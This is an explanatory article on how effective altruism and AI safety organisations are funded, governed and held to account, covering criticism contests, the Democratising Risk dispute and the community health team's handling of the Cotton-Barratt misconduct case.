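# Accountability and internal criticism in effective altruism and AI safety organisations

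## What these organisations are and who can hold them to account

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. It took shape around 2010. Its early supporters mostly asked which charities save the most lives per dollar, and their stock example was insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The movement later took up farm animals, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety is the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Many people in it have no connection with effective altruism, but the two share staff, donors and a good deal of history.

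Neither effective altruism nor AI safety has a head office. Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has the most official-sounding name, but it supports the movement without directing it. Anyone who wants to hold "effective altruism" to account therefore has to start by picking an organisation.

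### The organisations and their money

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, the oldest of the charities, in 2007 after working at a hedge fund. It researches charities and recommends a few, and in its 2024 financial year it passed about $397 million from donors on to them. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the doctor Bernadette Young founded Giving What We Can in Oxford. About 11,500 people have joined it, most by pledging at least a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and its main discussion site, the EA Forum, and employs a community health team that takes complaints. CEA ended 2025 with 66 core staff and spent $21.8 million on operations that year, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

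For years CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were projects of Effective Ventures (EV) rather than separate legal bodies. EV, a pair of charities, one British and one American, was legally responsible for them. (EV itself was first called the Centre for Effective Altruism.) By late 2022 it held around a dozen projects, and its governance had not kept up with its growth. In November 2023 the British trustees decided to make every project independent and take on no new ones. EV UK (2025) expected to wind down from 2026. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours have both left. CEA, which absorbed the grantmaker EA Funds in July 2025, was the last project left in EV at the start of 2026 and aimed to leave by the middle of the year.

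Some AI safety nonprofits do technical or policy research, some train newcomers, and some test AI companies' models. Two of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the course provider BlueDot Impact, were also once part of EV.

The dominant grantmaker for these organisations is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and had directed more than $4 billion by June 2025. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis put its 2025 grants at roughly $840 million, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. Davis concludes that the movement's money increasingly circulates among its own members. Zachary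 Robinson, CEA's chief executive, told eNCA that global health has for many years received much more than AI. Both can be right, because Davis counts one grantmaker in one year and Robinson was speaking of the whole movement, including GiveWell's donors. For accountability, the split between causes matters less than how few people provide the money. CEA lists "overdependence on a single funder" among the risks it wants to reduce.

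Some of these organisations are companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In October 2025 it reorganised as a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit) controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an important figure in EA's early days, though he now keeps his distance from the movement. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when he and Amodei were students, they spent a car ride discussing which charities do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

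Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, at a record $1.5 trillion, may change who funds the organisations described above. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, or about 130 times what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders made their promise voluntarily and can revoke it. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If the money comes, the nonprofits will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but some AI safety groups will be seeking grants from the shareholders of a company they are supposed to scrutinise.

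### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" loosely, often as a synonym for openness or good conduct. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning that is easier to test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

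On this definition, accountability takes more than transparency. Putting reports online helps, but perhaps nobody in particular has the job of reading them or the standing to ask a follow-up question. For Bovens, punishment must be possible but need not always follow, and it can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum that judges can also leave punishment to another body, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament acts on it. In the same way, a critic with no power can matter if a donor or a board member is reading.

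In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. This distinction is useful here because effective altruists prize candour and often practise it, but a candid organisation may still have nobody entitled to question it.

The trustees of a British charity such as EV UK must file accounts and an annual report with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The commission can demand information, open a formal inquiry and, in serious cases, remove trustees. This arrangement meets every part of the definition. But the commission checks whether trustees ran the charity properly and within its purposes, not whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere, which is the question effective altruists set themselves.

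A nonprofit that depends on grants reports most fully to its funder, through proposals, progress reports and conversations with a grant officer, and the funder then decides whether to renew its support. CEA relied on its main funder, Open Philanthropy, even for money to separate from its legal host, EV. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to EV towards the cost of making CEA independent, and a second grant to EV's American arm for the same purpose.

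Anthropic is a more complicated case. Like OpenAI it is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Humanity cannot enforce this. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two further centres of power:

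- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board.
- A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on any general matter, even if they all agree. Employees hold a class of shares that votes only on certain matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the trust controls the board only as long as the people it supervises accept that control. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

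### Who can ask, and what they can do

Seven groups have some claim to an account from organisations like these. Their powers differ enormously.

| Who | What they can ask for | What they can do about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Anything inside the organisation | Dismiss the chief executive, change course, close the organisation |
| Funders | Plans, budgets, results | Refuse or attach conditions to the next grant |
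| Regulators | Whatever the law obliges the organisation to file or hand over | Investigate, order changes, bring cases |
| Employees | Explanations from managers, with inside knowledge to check them against | Object, report outside, resign |
| Community members | Answers on the EA Forum or at conferences | Stop donating, volunteering or attending |
| Intended beneficiaries | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
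| Journalists | Comment, documents, interviews | Publish |

Boards have the widest formal powers, and EV's trustees used theirs to wind up the organisation. But a board of part-time volunteers relies on managers for its information. Funders often get better answers, because applicants want their money, but few people can hold the funders themselves to account. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it has no outside donors to lose, and it answers only to the couple who endowed it, the tax authorities and state regulators.

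The row for beneficiaries is the most unusual, because a dissatisfied customer can take business elsewhere, but a family that receives a bed net did not pay for it and has no vote in the charity that sent it. Aid groups can at least survey recipients, and some do. Nobody can survey farm animals or the future generations for whom much AI safety work is done, so the organisation itself or its funder usually judges whether work for them succeeded.

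The movement's lack of a leader also creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a decision and outsiders struggle to find the one who should answer for it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told eNCA that having no leader is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader also means that people with a complaint about the movement as a whole have nobody to send it to.

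### Leaving and speaking up

Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave or can stay and complain. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit, as when a shopper switches brands, and voice, as when a party member argues at a meeting. Exit is quick, but managers who see the numbers fall have to guess why. Voice gives them the reasons but takes more work. In a later article, Hirschman recalled that the book had treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty holds a person back, and voice as typically requiring time, effort and perhaps money.

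Exit is seldom easy in effective altruism and AI safety. Someone who resigns from one nonprofit may need the next grant or reference from people who funded it or sat on its board. Their friends and housemates may work at the nonprofit. A person who believes the work could help prevent a catastrophe also gives up more than a salary by leaving. This is loyalty in Hirschman's sense. Anthropic staff also have shares that they cannot yet sell.

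Exit and voice can reinforce each other, because managers listen more to people they need to keep. The best AI researchers are very scarce, which gives them influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's policy positions to how quickly its technology was advancing, so staff may have had less influence than they claim. Few people at a small charity have comparable leverage, and if a critic leaves, the organisation may simply lose the person who understood the problem best.

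### Funder, colleague, friend

All of these relationships work differently when the same people are on both sides. The best-known case is Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which he led or co-led until 2023. He still sits on the five-member board of what is now Coefficient Giving. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board, and his brother-in-law is chief executive. A researcher who wants to publish something damaging about Anthropic may therefore depend on grants from an organisation with a director who works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that Karnofsky has ever tried to influence a grant decision, but the researcher has no way of checking and may choose not to take the risk of publishing.

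The new board of 80,000 Hours shows the same overlap on a smaller scale. The directors that 80,000 Hours announced for its main legal entity included Alex Lawsen, who had managed its careers advising and then gone to work at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the charity. Another was Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer, who had sat on a board of EV while EV was legally responsible for 80,000 Hours. Lawsen now helps to supervise former colleagues. Having worked for both the charity and its funder makes Lawsen a well-informed director, but it also means that a complaint about 80,000 Hours might reach the same person at the board and at the funder.

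Robinson ran both EV's American charity and CEA while CEA was still one of EV's projects. He thought it would have been better to split the roles between two people. A long search for his replacement at EV found nobody with enough experience and knowledge of the movement, so he kept both jobs, cut back his work at EV and disclosed conflicts of interest to its board.

The shortage behind that failed search is real. CEA says that few communications staff have enough context, skills and "values alignment" (agreement with the movement's goals and ways of thinking), and that competition for them is fierce. Each such requirement makes it more likely that the next hire, grant officer or director already knows the people they will have to question. After 2022, EV's boards began to give more weight to operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA when choosing new members,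 though they still wanted people who knew the movement well.

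## Open criticism: forums, prizes and public lists of mistakes

Anyone can criticise these organisations in public, even without a board seat or a friend at a funder. Effective altruists invite criticism on open web forums, in contests with cash prizes and on pages where organisations list their own mistakes. These channels fit Bovens's definition of accountability only loosely, because readers can ask questions and damage reputations but usually cannot force anyone to reply.

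### GiveWell under false names

The earliest well-known case of open criticism came from outsiders. In December 2007 GiveWell was in its first year and had just featured in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal on the same day, according to the philanthropy trade magazine Alliance. Holden Karnofsky used one account on the discussion site MetaFilter, "geremiah", to ask for recommendations of charities, and another, "Holden0", to recommend GiveWell. MetaFilter users exposed him on 31 December in a thread titled *GiveWell, or Give 'em Hell?* (2007). He and his GiveWell co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, had also promoted the organisation on several blogs and email lists while hiding who they were.

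On 3 January the board removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary but kept him on as a programme officer. In its public statement (GiveWell, 2008), it called the deception "indefensible". The board also offered refunds to everyone who had donated since 1 December, posted audio of its meeting and promised a rule requiring staff and directors to disclose their affiliation when they write about GiveWell. Readers asked why Hassenfeld had not been penalised. He then told the board about a comment he had posted as "Talia", and GiveWell announced a $5,000 penalty for him in *Updated* (2008). Karnofsky was fined the same amount, although readers had to press for the figure. GiveWell later said that half of the combined $10,000 would pay for Karnofsky's professional training and the rest would go to charities.

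Some readers were not satisfied. The chairman and the treasurer had added a personal note vouching for Karnofsky, whom they knew from earlier work. One commenter quoted a director, Tim Ogden, who had seen some of the unsigned promotion beforehand and had not thought it a problem. The board had just made Ogden its interim secretary. Another commenter, Jeff Trexler, said people had gone public instead of writing to the board because a complaint to a director is "likely to disappear into the ether". He thought the board had given the next person less reason to complain privately by praising Karnofsky's value.

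The board questioned and punished the founders only after outsiders had investigated them. Karnofsky later returned to lead GiveWell and, as co-executive director, told readers of the forum LessWrong that GiveWell disclosed the incident on a public list of its shortcomings, linked from the site's main navigation.

CEA and 80,000 Hours have also published lists of their mistakes. These lists save donors from having to search for past errors, and they give critics material. A judge in a later contest remarked that an anonymous review of CEA's record was possible largely because CEA had been so open. But each organisation writes its own list, and outsiders can't easily tell what it omits.

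### How the forums sort criticism

Much of the equivalent discussion about AI safety takes place on LessWrong, an older site for people interested in reasoning well. On both LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with a long record of popular contributions count for more. A critic therefore needs some goodwill from established members to reach everyone else. In the comments on an anonymous essay, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), one reader felt uncomfortable that one person's opinion should outweigh another's. Another complained that the front page showed only three posts at a time from the "Community" section, which is for arguments about the movement itself.

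Critics often use pseudonyms, and the moderators protect them. During a heated exchange in 2023, they banned a pseudonymous commenter for a month for falsely attributing insulting statements to an opponent. They also asked someone writing under his own name to stay out of threads involving that commenter, and reminded him that revealing people's identities broke the rules. A person who had written pseudonymously about sexual relationships in the community thought most other communities would have ignored the post or tried to identify its author.

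The same year, an anonymous Forum account called Omega posted long critiques of two AI safety groups, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the London company Conjecture. Readers can check an anonymous critic's claims about published research, but they have a much harder time checking claims about what staff said in private, because they cannot tell how close the writer was to events.

### Paying for criticism

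In *Announcing a contest: EA Criticism and Red Teaming* (2022), the Forum's team offered $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for each top winner. "Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a plan or an argument to find its weak points. The contest drew 341 submissions, and the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

Alex Bates won $25,000 for two essays, one of which rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised its lack of uncertainty analysis. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new framework in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about decisions that affect who will exist. Seven runners-up got $5,000 each and twenty others got $1,000 each.

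Four of the ten larger prizes went to critiques of particular organisations, so the judges did not reward only criticism of ideas or entirely spare the people in power. Nuño Sempere estimated that $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health. Anonymous writers won $5,000 each for criticising the work of CEA and of Animal Charity Evaluators. Judges with a conflict of interest recused themselves in several of these cases. This record is better than the contest's detractors allow, but these entries dealt with grants, staffing and spreadsheets, and none of the ten winners asked whether a leader or a major donor deserved the trust people placed in them.

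An entry that did come close to that question won nothing, though one judge, after some hesitation, listed it among the near misses. Its pseudonymous author argued that the movement had a conflict of interest over Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of its biggest donors, and that 80,000 Hours had given him flattering coverage. FTX collapsed that November, weeks after the judges announced the results, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. A prize would probably not have exposed him, because the author had warned about incentives, not fraud, but it would have shown readers that the question was fair.

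A judge who read 170 entries had a different explanation for the shortage of radical winners. *What I learned from the criticism contest* (2022) describes most entries as repeating the same points, some of them first made around 2011. The judge accepted that the movement might be ignoring its critics, but thought the critics might also not have read earlier work. In the judge's view, a fundamental challenge does not persuade anyone immediately. It changes what a reader notices over about three years, and by then nobody remembers to credit the critic. This is plausible, and it is a serious problem for any prize with a deadline.

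Mowshowitz, in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), welcomed paid public criticism but urged people to read the contest announcement for signs of what the judges would not reward. He listed 21 unstated assumptions he thought the organisers had made, and they awarded him $1,000. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for an essay that described "EA judo", the habit of answering a valid outside criticism by saying that the critic has only shown how to do effective altruism better. His prize was arguably an example of this, since it treated his criticism as a contribution to effective altruism.

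### Which criticisms moved money

The decision most clearly traced to an entry concerns treatment for intestinal worms. GiveWell's estimate for deworming charities rested mainly on a trial in Kenya and assumed that a treated child would earn slightly more throughout a 40-year working life. In July 2022 Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, pointed out that the gain in earnings appeared to shrink across follow-ups at roughly 10, 15 and 20 years.

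GiveWell agreed that it had given this too little weight. In Cohen's *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023) the calculation goes as follows:

- If the three follow-ups are noisy measurements of one constant effect, the lifetime benefit comes to 0.115 on GiveWell's scale.
- If the effect really fades, the benefit comes to 0.093.
- Cohen gave each reading a weight of 50%, which yields 0.104, about 10% less than before.

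Cohen acknowledged that the 50% is a judgement call. GiveWell guessed that an earlier correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. The three critics received $1,000 from the Forum's contest, and GiveWell gave their institute $20,000. But the critics work on such questions professionally, so they might have done the analysis without a prize.

Their critique helped prompt GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest later in 2022, which drew 49 entries. A researcher broke these into 100 suggestions and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each. GiveWell expected one first-prize entry to change its estimate for a water programme by 5 to 10%, and thought the contest was unlikely to add or remove any recommended charity. The other first prize went to Noah Haber, who argued that when a funder ranks programmes by its best guess of their value, those with the weakest evidence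 tend to rank too high, because chance overestimates move programmes up the list. GiveWell then began testing how its results changed when it varied one input at a time. In 2024 a Forum user looked for a grant investigation that accounted for the uncertainty in all the inputs together, and could not find one.

Criticism by GiveWell's own staff has redirected more money. In 2023 they red-teamed GiveWell's four top charities and found 4 mistakes and 10 areas needing more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) estimates that, out of roughly $340 million in 2024, the exercise led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made and prevented about $20 million in others. Most of the change came from checking figures for death and disease against more than one source. In Chad, GiveWell's usual source had badly understated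 malaria, and the correction sent more than $29 million there. GiveWell is assessing its own work and calls the estimates rough, but it also published unflattering scores, including 4 out of 10 for its progress on factors that its models may miss.

The staff had an advantage over outside critics because they knew which numbers drove decisions and their colleagues expected to act on the answer. They were also working on a question with a measurable result. Open Philanthropy held a prize contest for challenges to its views on AI, a subject with no comparable result to check against. One of its employees said that the winning entries had not collectively changed the judges' views very much.

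In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a Forum user who wanted the prizes to return wrote that, as they understood it, the prizes had ended because FTX was funding them. If so, the Forum's big criticism contest was paid for by the same donor that the losing entry had warned about.

### "Democratising Risk" and the fear of funders

The best-known complaint about how the movement treats critics came a few months before the contest, when Zoe Cremer published an account of how colleagues had received a paper she wrote with Kemp. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), published alongside her account, argued that the usual ways of studying existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) were not yet adequate and might even increase harm.

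*Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions and was reviewed by more than 20 people before publication. Cremer and Kemp chose about half of the reviewers expecting them to be sceptical. Many engaged generously, but others accused the pair of bad intentions. Some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. In the post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Several people thanked them privately but did not want to be associated with the arguments.

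Funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill apologised for what the pair had been through and offered to find money for similar work. A grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against anyone. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted that a funder would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the organisation wanted to pay for critiques.

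Cremer said she did not know whether the fears were justified. Her account is good evidence that senior people expected funders to punish critics and acted on that expectation, but not that a funder actually punished anyone. The difference may not matter much to a junior researcher, since a supervisor who fears losing a grant can block a paper without any funder knowing.

One reader found the paper badly argued and thought that funders are entitled to stop supporting people who keep producing poor work. Others replied that funding must not depend on agreeing with the funder. Both principles are reasonable, but a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the funder objected to the quality of their work or to their views. The funders know that people guess at their reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes*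 that he kept meeting misconceptions about what his team funded and why. A reader asked why his clarifications did not mention Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money.

### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023 about ten people anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words. They wrote it unpaid, and most were living on insecure grants or savings. Their central distinction was between "shallow" critiques, which propose a technical adjustment in the movement's own vocabulary, and "deep" ones, which question its basic assumptions or prominent figures. They argued that the movement loves shallow critiques and resists deep ones. They stayed anonymous because they believed a reputation for deep criticism would spread quickly among a few closely connected funders.

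They also proposed a long list of reforms, some of them taken from an earlier list by Cremer, with suggested timescales and asterisks against the ones they were less sure about. Their ideas included enthusiastic funding for deep critiques, changes to how the Forum weights votes and more attention to postcolonial critiques of Western academia. (Their and Cremer's argument that shared beliefs weaken a group's judgement is a separate matter.)

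Many readers liked parts of the essay, but it met two strong objections. Some thought it presented a general left-wing programme as neutral advice about good thinking, and pointed out that its list of neglected critics contained few conservatives. Others asked for one example of a high-quality deep critique that the movement had failed to consider. The writers answered that fear stops people from publishing, so examples are bound to be scarce. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test. They did have one good example, the conflict-of-interest entry from the contest.

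Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied in a long comment, collected in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*. He thanked the writers and regretted that they felt a need for anonymity. He said that a funder has to judge applicants but should avoid creating perverse incentives. The writers had already said that they believed funders who made such promises, but they doubted whether the promises would hold when they looked at which projects actually got money.

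*Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* (2023) argued that the whole reform debate was too vague and suggested raising a modest sum to pay someone to draft detailed plans. A more official effort followed. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Julia Wise (2023) named its three main participants as herself (CEA's community health team), Sam Donald (Open Philanthropy) and Ozzie Gooen (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute). About a dozen others gave input. Two of the three main participants therefore worked for the organisations that most needed examining, though few outsiders would have had the knowledge or the time to do the work.

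Some of what the critics wanted happened. For instance, EV strengthened its whistleblower protections and its rules on conflicts of interest. But Zachary Robinson, who ran EV's American charity, did not credit the essay for EV's reforms, which he attributed mainly to the FTX collapse and partly to other events, including a misconduct case.

### What criticism costs the people who receive it

But Robinson also complained that criticism puts people off leadership roles. He wrote that when EV was looking for chief executives and directors, candidates knew that the jobs were highly visible and that the Forum would magnify any criticism. Many people in senior roles had found them "immensely stressful and emotionally draining", and they often could not defend a decision because the reasons were confidential. Robinson wanted the community to counter this by celebrating people who take on leadership,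 and he praised the campaigner Holly Elmore for describing the downsides of criticism well.

He has a point, especially given the shortage of candidates he had already run into. But he named other deterrents, such as the long hours and the fact that EV was closing, and he did not say how many people criticism had put off. He also found that people were overwhelmingly kind to him in private, which suggests that leaders get a harsher picture of opinion from the Forum than they would from talking to its users.

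Replying takes time that leaders would rather spend elsewhere. Robinson told readers of his long account of EV's reforms that he would probably not comment much. Karnofsky once admitted that he had put off answering comments for months. Both were free to do so, since the Forum cannot require anyone to reply.

Critics also weigh the burden of speaking up against the chance that it will change anything. A director who resigned from EV's American board in 2023, in serious disagreement with the board and other leaders, planned to publish the reasons, then decided against it for a time. The director later explained that writing them up was a heavy burden and seemed unlikely to make a difference, but did not cite fear of losing a grant. Another Forum user was baffled that the movement would spend hundreds of hours on criticism contests but would not pay one investigator to review what had gone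 wrong with FTX.

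## Complaints about personal conduct

Complaints of harassment are harder to air in public than spreadsheet errors, which critics can post on the EA Forum for anyone to check. The complainant may fear exposure, and the accused may be innocent. In a company, the human resources (HR) department can question staff about such a complaint and recommend dismissal. Effective altruism has no common employer and no membership to revoke, and an incident may happen at a party or in a shared house, between people who work for different charities.

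According to the Vox article *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), someone can usually get to the truth with enough effort, but often nobody knows whose job it is to find it or what to do afterwards. A respected organisation can do little more than ban a person from its own events. The writer had come to think that most people lack the skills to investigate misconduct, especially as unpaid work in their free time.

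The nearest thing to a common complaints office is the community health team at CEA, which has taken such reports since 2015.

### How the team handles a complaint

Anyone can write to the team, and CEA's *Contact our team* asks people to have "a low bar" for doing so, since several minor reports may add up to a pattern. The web form accepts anonymous reports, although the team can do less if it can't reply. *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2024) explains that people can also come for advice or to talk over something that made them uncomfortable. Wise, Low and Darnell were the team's caseworkers at the time, and a complainant can ask for any caseworker to stay out of a case.

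Some national groups have their own channels. EA UK names a staff member and a volunteer who take complaints, and EACH, which takes reports in Switzerland, tries to answer requests for contact within three days. Both also point people to CEA's team.

CEA's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets complainants limit how the team shares and acts on their information. They can restrict it to one caseworker, ask that the accused never learn of the conversation, or ask the team to act only if someone else complains. The more confidentiality they request, the less the team can do, because some steps would let the accused guess who had spoken.

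The promise of confidentiality has limits, many of which concern EV, CEA's legal host when the policy took effect. Caseworkers may have to tell EV's managers or lawyers about misconduct at an EV event, harassment of an EV employee, or serious misconduct by anyone associated with EV or effective altruism. People can therefore first email an assistant a name, along with decoy names if they like, to find out whether that person works for EV. CEA says that since 2015 the team has stepped in once because of serious danger, and that EV has shared private case information once for legal reasons, with the consent of everyone concerned. CEA also admits to a few mistakes over confidentiality.

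The caseworkers cannot force anyone to talk. They listen to the complainant, ask questions and, with permission, contact other people who were involved. They may then speak to the accused about changing their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's conferences, or warn other groups and organisations, which can include funders. They may also refer the complainant to an employer's HR staff, a lawyer or the police. In one fictionalised example on CEA's site, several people report a man called Frank. CEA stops admitting him to its programmes for a time and advises the organiser of his local group on setting limits, but leaves decisions about the group to the organiser.

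The complainant largely determines whether the accused can respond. In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) described the aim as reducing the risk of harm while being fair to the accused, and called this a tricky balance. Someone who loses a conference place over a report they have never seen cannot correct errors in it. But if Wise's team always confronted the accused, fewer people would report harm.

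Outsiders see little of the results. Wise has published anonymised summaries of the cases from one twelve-month period, but they date from when the team took on more minor problems than it does now. *My experience with the Community Health team* praised the team's handling of a case of inappropriate touching at a CEA conference in 2021, and a commenter who had sent a few people to the team had heard only good reports. These accounts show that the process can work well, but people whose cases went badly may be less inclined to describe them.

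### The Cotton-Barratt case

Owen Cotton-Barratt began advising CEA's chief executive part-time in 2017 and joined the board of EV UK in 2020. On 3 February 2023 TIME magazine published a report on harassment in the movement. In it, a woman alleged that an influential man, whom TIME did not name, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, expected her to stay at his home and made an explicit sexual remark to her.

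The man was Cotton-Barratt, as Julia Wise told the boards of both EV charities that same day. He resigned on 11 February, and the next day the British trustees reported the matter to the Charity Commission. The remaining trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced the resignation on 20 February. They wrote that his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes and regretted his behaviour in other cases too.

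Wise had known about the allegation since 2021, when the woman reported it to her, several years after the events. As the woman wished, Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and warned several of his colleagues. Researchers he mentored received an email inviting them to bring any concerns to Wise. Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman told Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

Wise's handling of the case had worked less well as a way of protecting other people. She was a friend of Cotton-Barratt, and he was a trustee of the charity that legally employed her. She also learned of other troubling situations, one from a third party, one by asking a woman on a hunch and one from Cotton-Barratt himself. Two of the people she told about some of this sat on EV's boards, but she told Toby Ord as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute, and Nicole Ross as her own colleague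 and later manager. When a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated Cotton-Barratt without the TIME article, Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have told the board, but might not have.

EV's boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the team's. The investigators interviewed him, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. They chose women Wise already knew to have had relevant dealings with Cotton-Barratt, so the review may have missed others.

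EV published the boards' conclusions in early 2024. The boards agreed unanimously that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that this had upset several of them. They found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact someone who had asked him to stop. Some of the later incidents came after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. The boards called his behaviour sexual misconduct and said it had caused substantial harm.

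They barred him from EV's jobs, events and shared offices for two years from his resignation. He had to complete training before returning, and even after the ban he needed the boards' permission for overnight events or office membership. During the ban, any grant application he made to an EV project had to go to the boards, who could veto it.

Cotton-Barratt gave his own account in *A statement and an apology* (2023), which he updated that December and again in April 2025, when he added reflections on his blind spots about attraction and power. He called the overall impression from EV's findings "broadly accurate", said his actions had been wrong and harmful, and accepted the restrictions. However, he disputed some of the detail. He told the boards that the finding about repeated contact confused him, and he published his own view of each finding.

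The boards also found that the community health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had swayed Wise. But no rule required her to hand the case to a colleague or specified when she should alert the boards, and few people could check her decisions. The boards considered suspending or dismissing team members but decided against it.

Only the boards and their lawyers, not the people interviewed, saw the full report. Cotton-Barratt and the team did see a draft of the public summary and obtained small changes. The boards wrote that the team had handled some reports about him reasonably and others badly, but did not say which. They said this was to protect the witnesses' anonymity, and advised readers to draw weaker conclusions than they would from a fuller account. The boards were honest about this limit, but readers could not judge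 whether the penalties were right.

One man who had worked with Cotton-Barratt defended him, writing that he had misread people's feelings and was not a predator. Another commenter replied that such testimony proves little, because someone can treat his peers well and junior women badly. Publicity could also deter complaints. In 2023 two anonymous women called the reaction to his resignation disproportionate, and one said she would never report anything to the team now. She had felt free to complain when she expected a private conversation to follow, but not when she expected a scandal.

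### What changed afterwards

The boards ordered the team to write down its rules on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case. EV's lawyers had to approve these rules, and its two chief executives would settle any disagreement. In the comments on EV's findings, Wise said that caseworkers were now consulting one another more, especially when the accused had influence, and checking each month that they were following the agreed practices. On one difficult case, two of them reviewed the information separately and wrote down their own proposals before comparing them. The team was also working out how to get an independent opinion on complaints about EV's leaders or anyone else with power over the team.

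EV revised its misconduct policy too. It added more people to whom staff could report, specified which situations would go to senior managers, and set up an anonymous form for reporting directly to EV's executives. Zachary Robinson later conceded that staff might still struggle to work out which of three overlapping policies applied to them. The boards also began asking the community health team about candidates before appointing directors.

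In 2023 the code of conduct for the main conferences of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) banned "unwanted sexual attention, or sexual harassment of any kind" without defining either. A commenter argued that this left people unsure what to report and gave CEA too much discretion. A CEA organiser replied that a very specific list might fail to cover some harmful behaviour. Another reader preferred the code of a dance event, which listed whom to approach and what would happen next. A code can include examples without being a complete list, so the organiser's objection is a weak reason for leaving them out.

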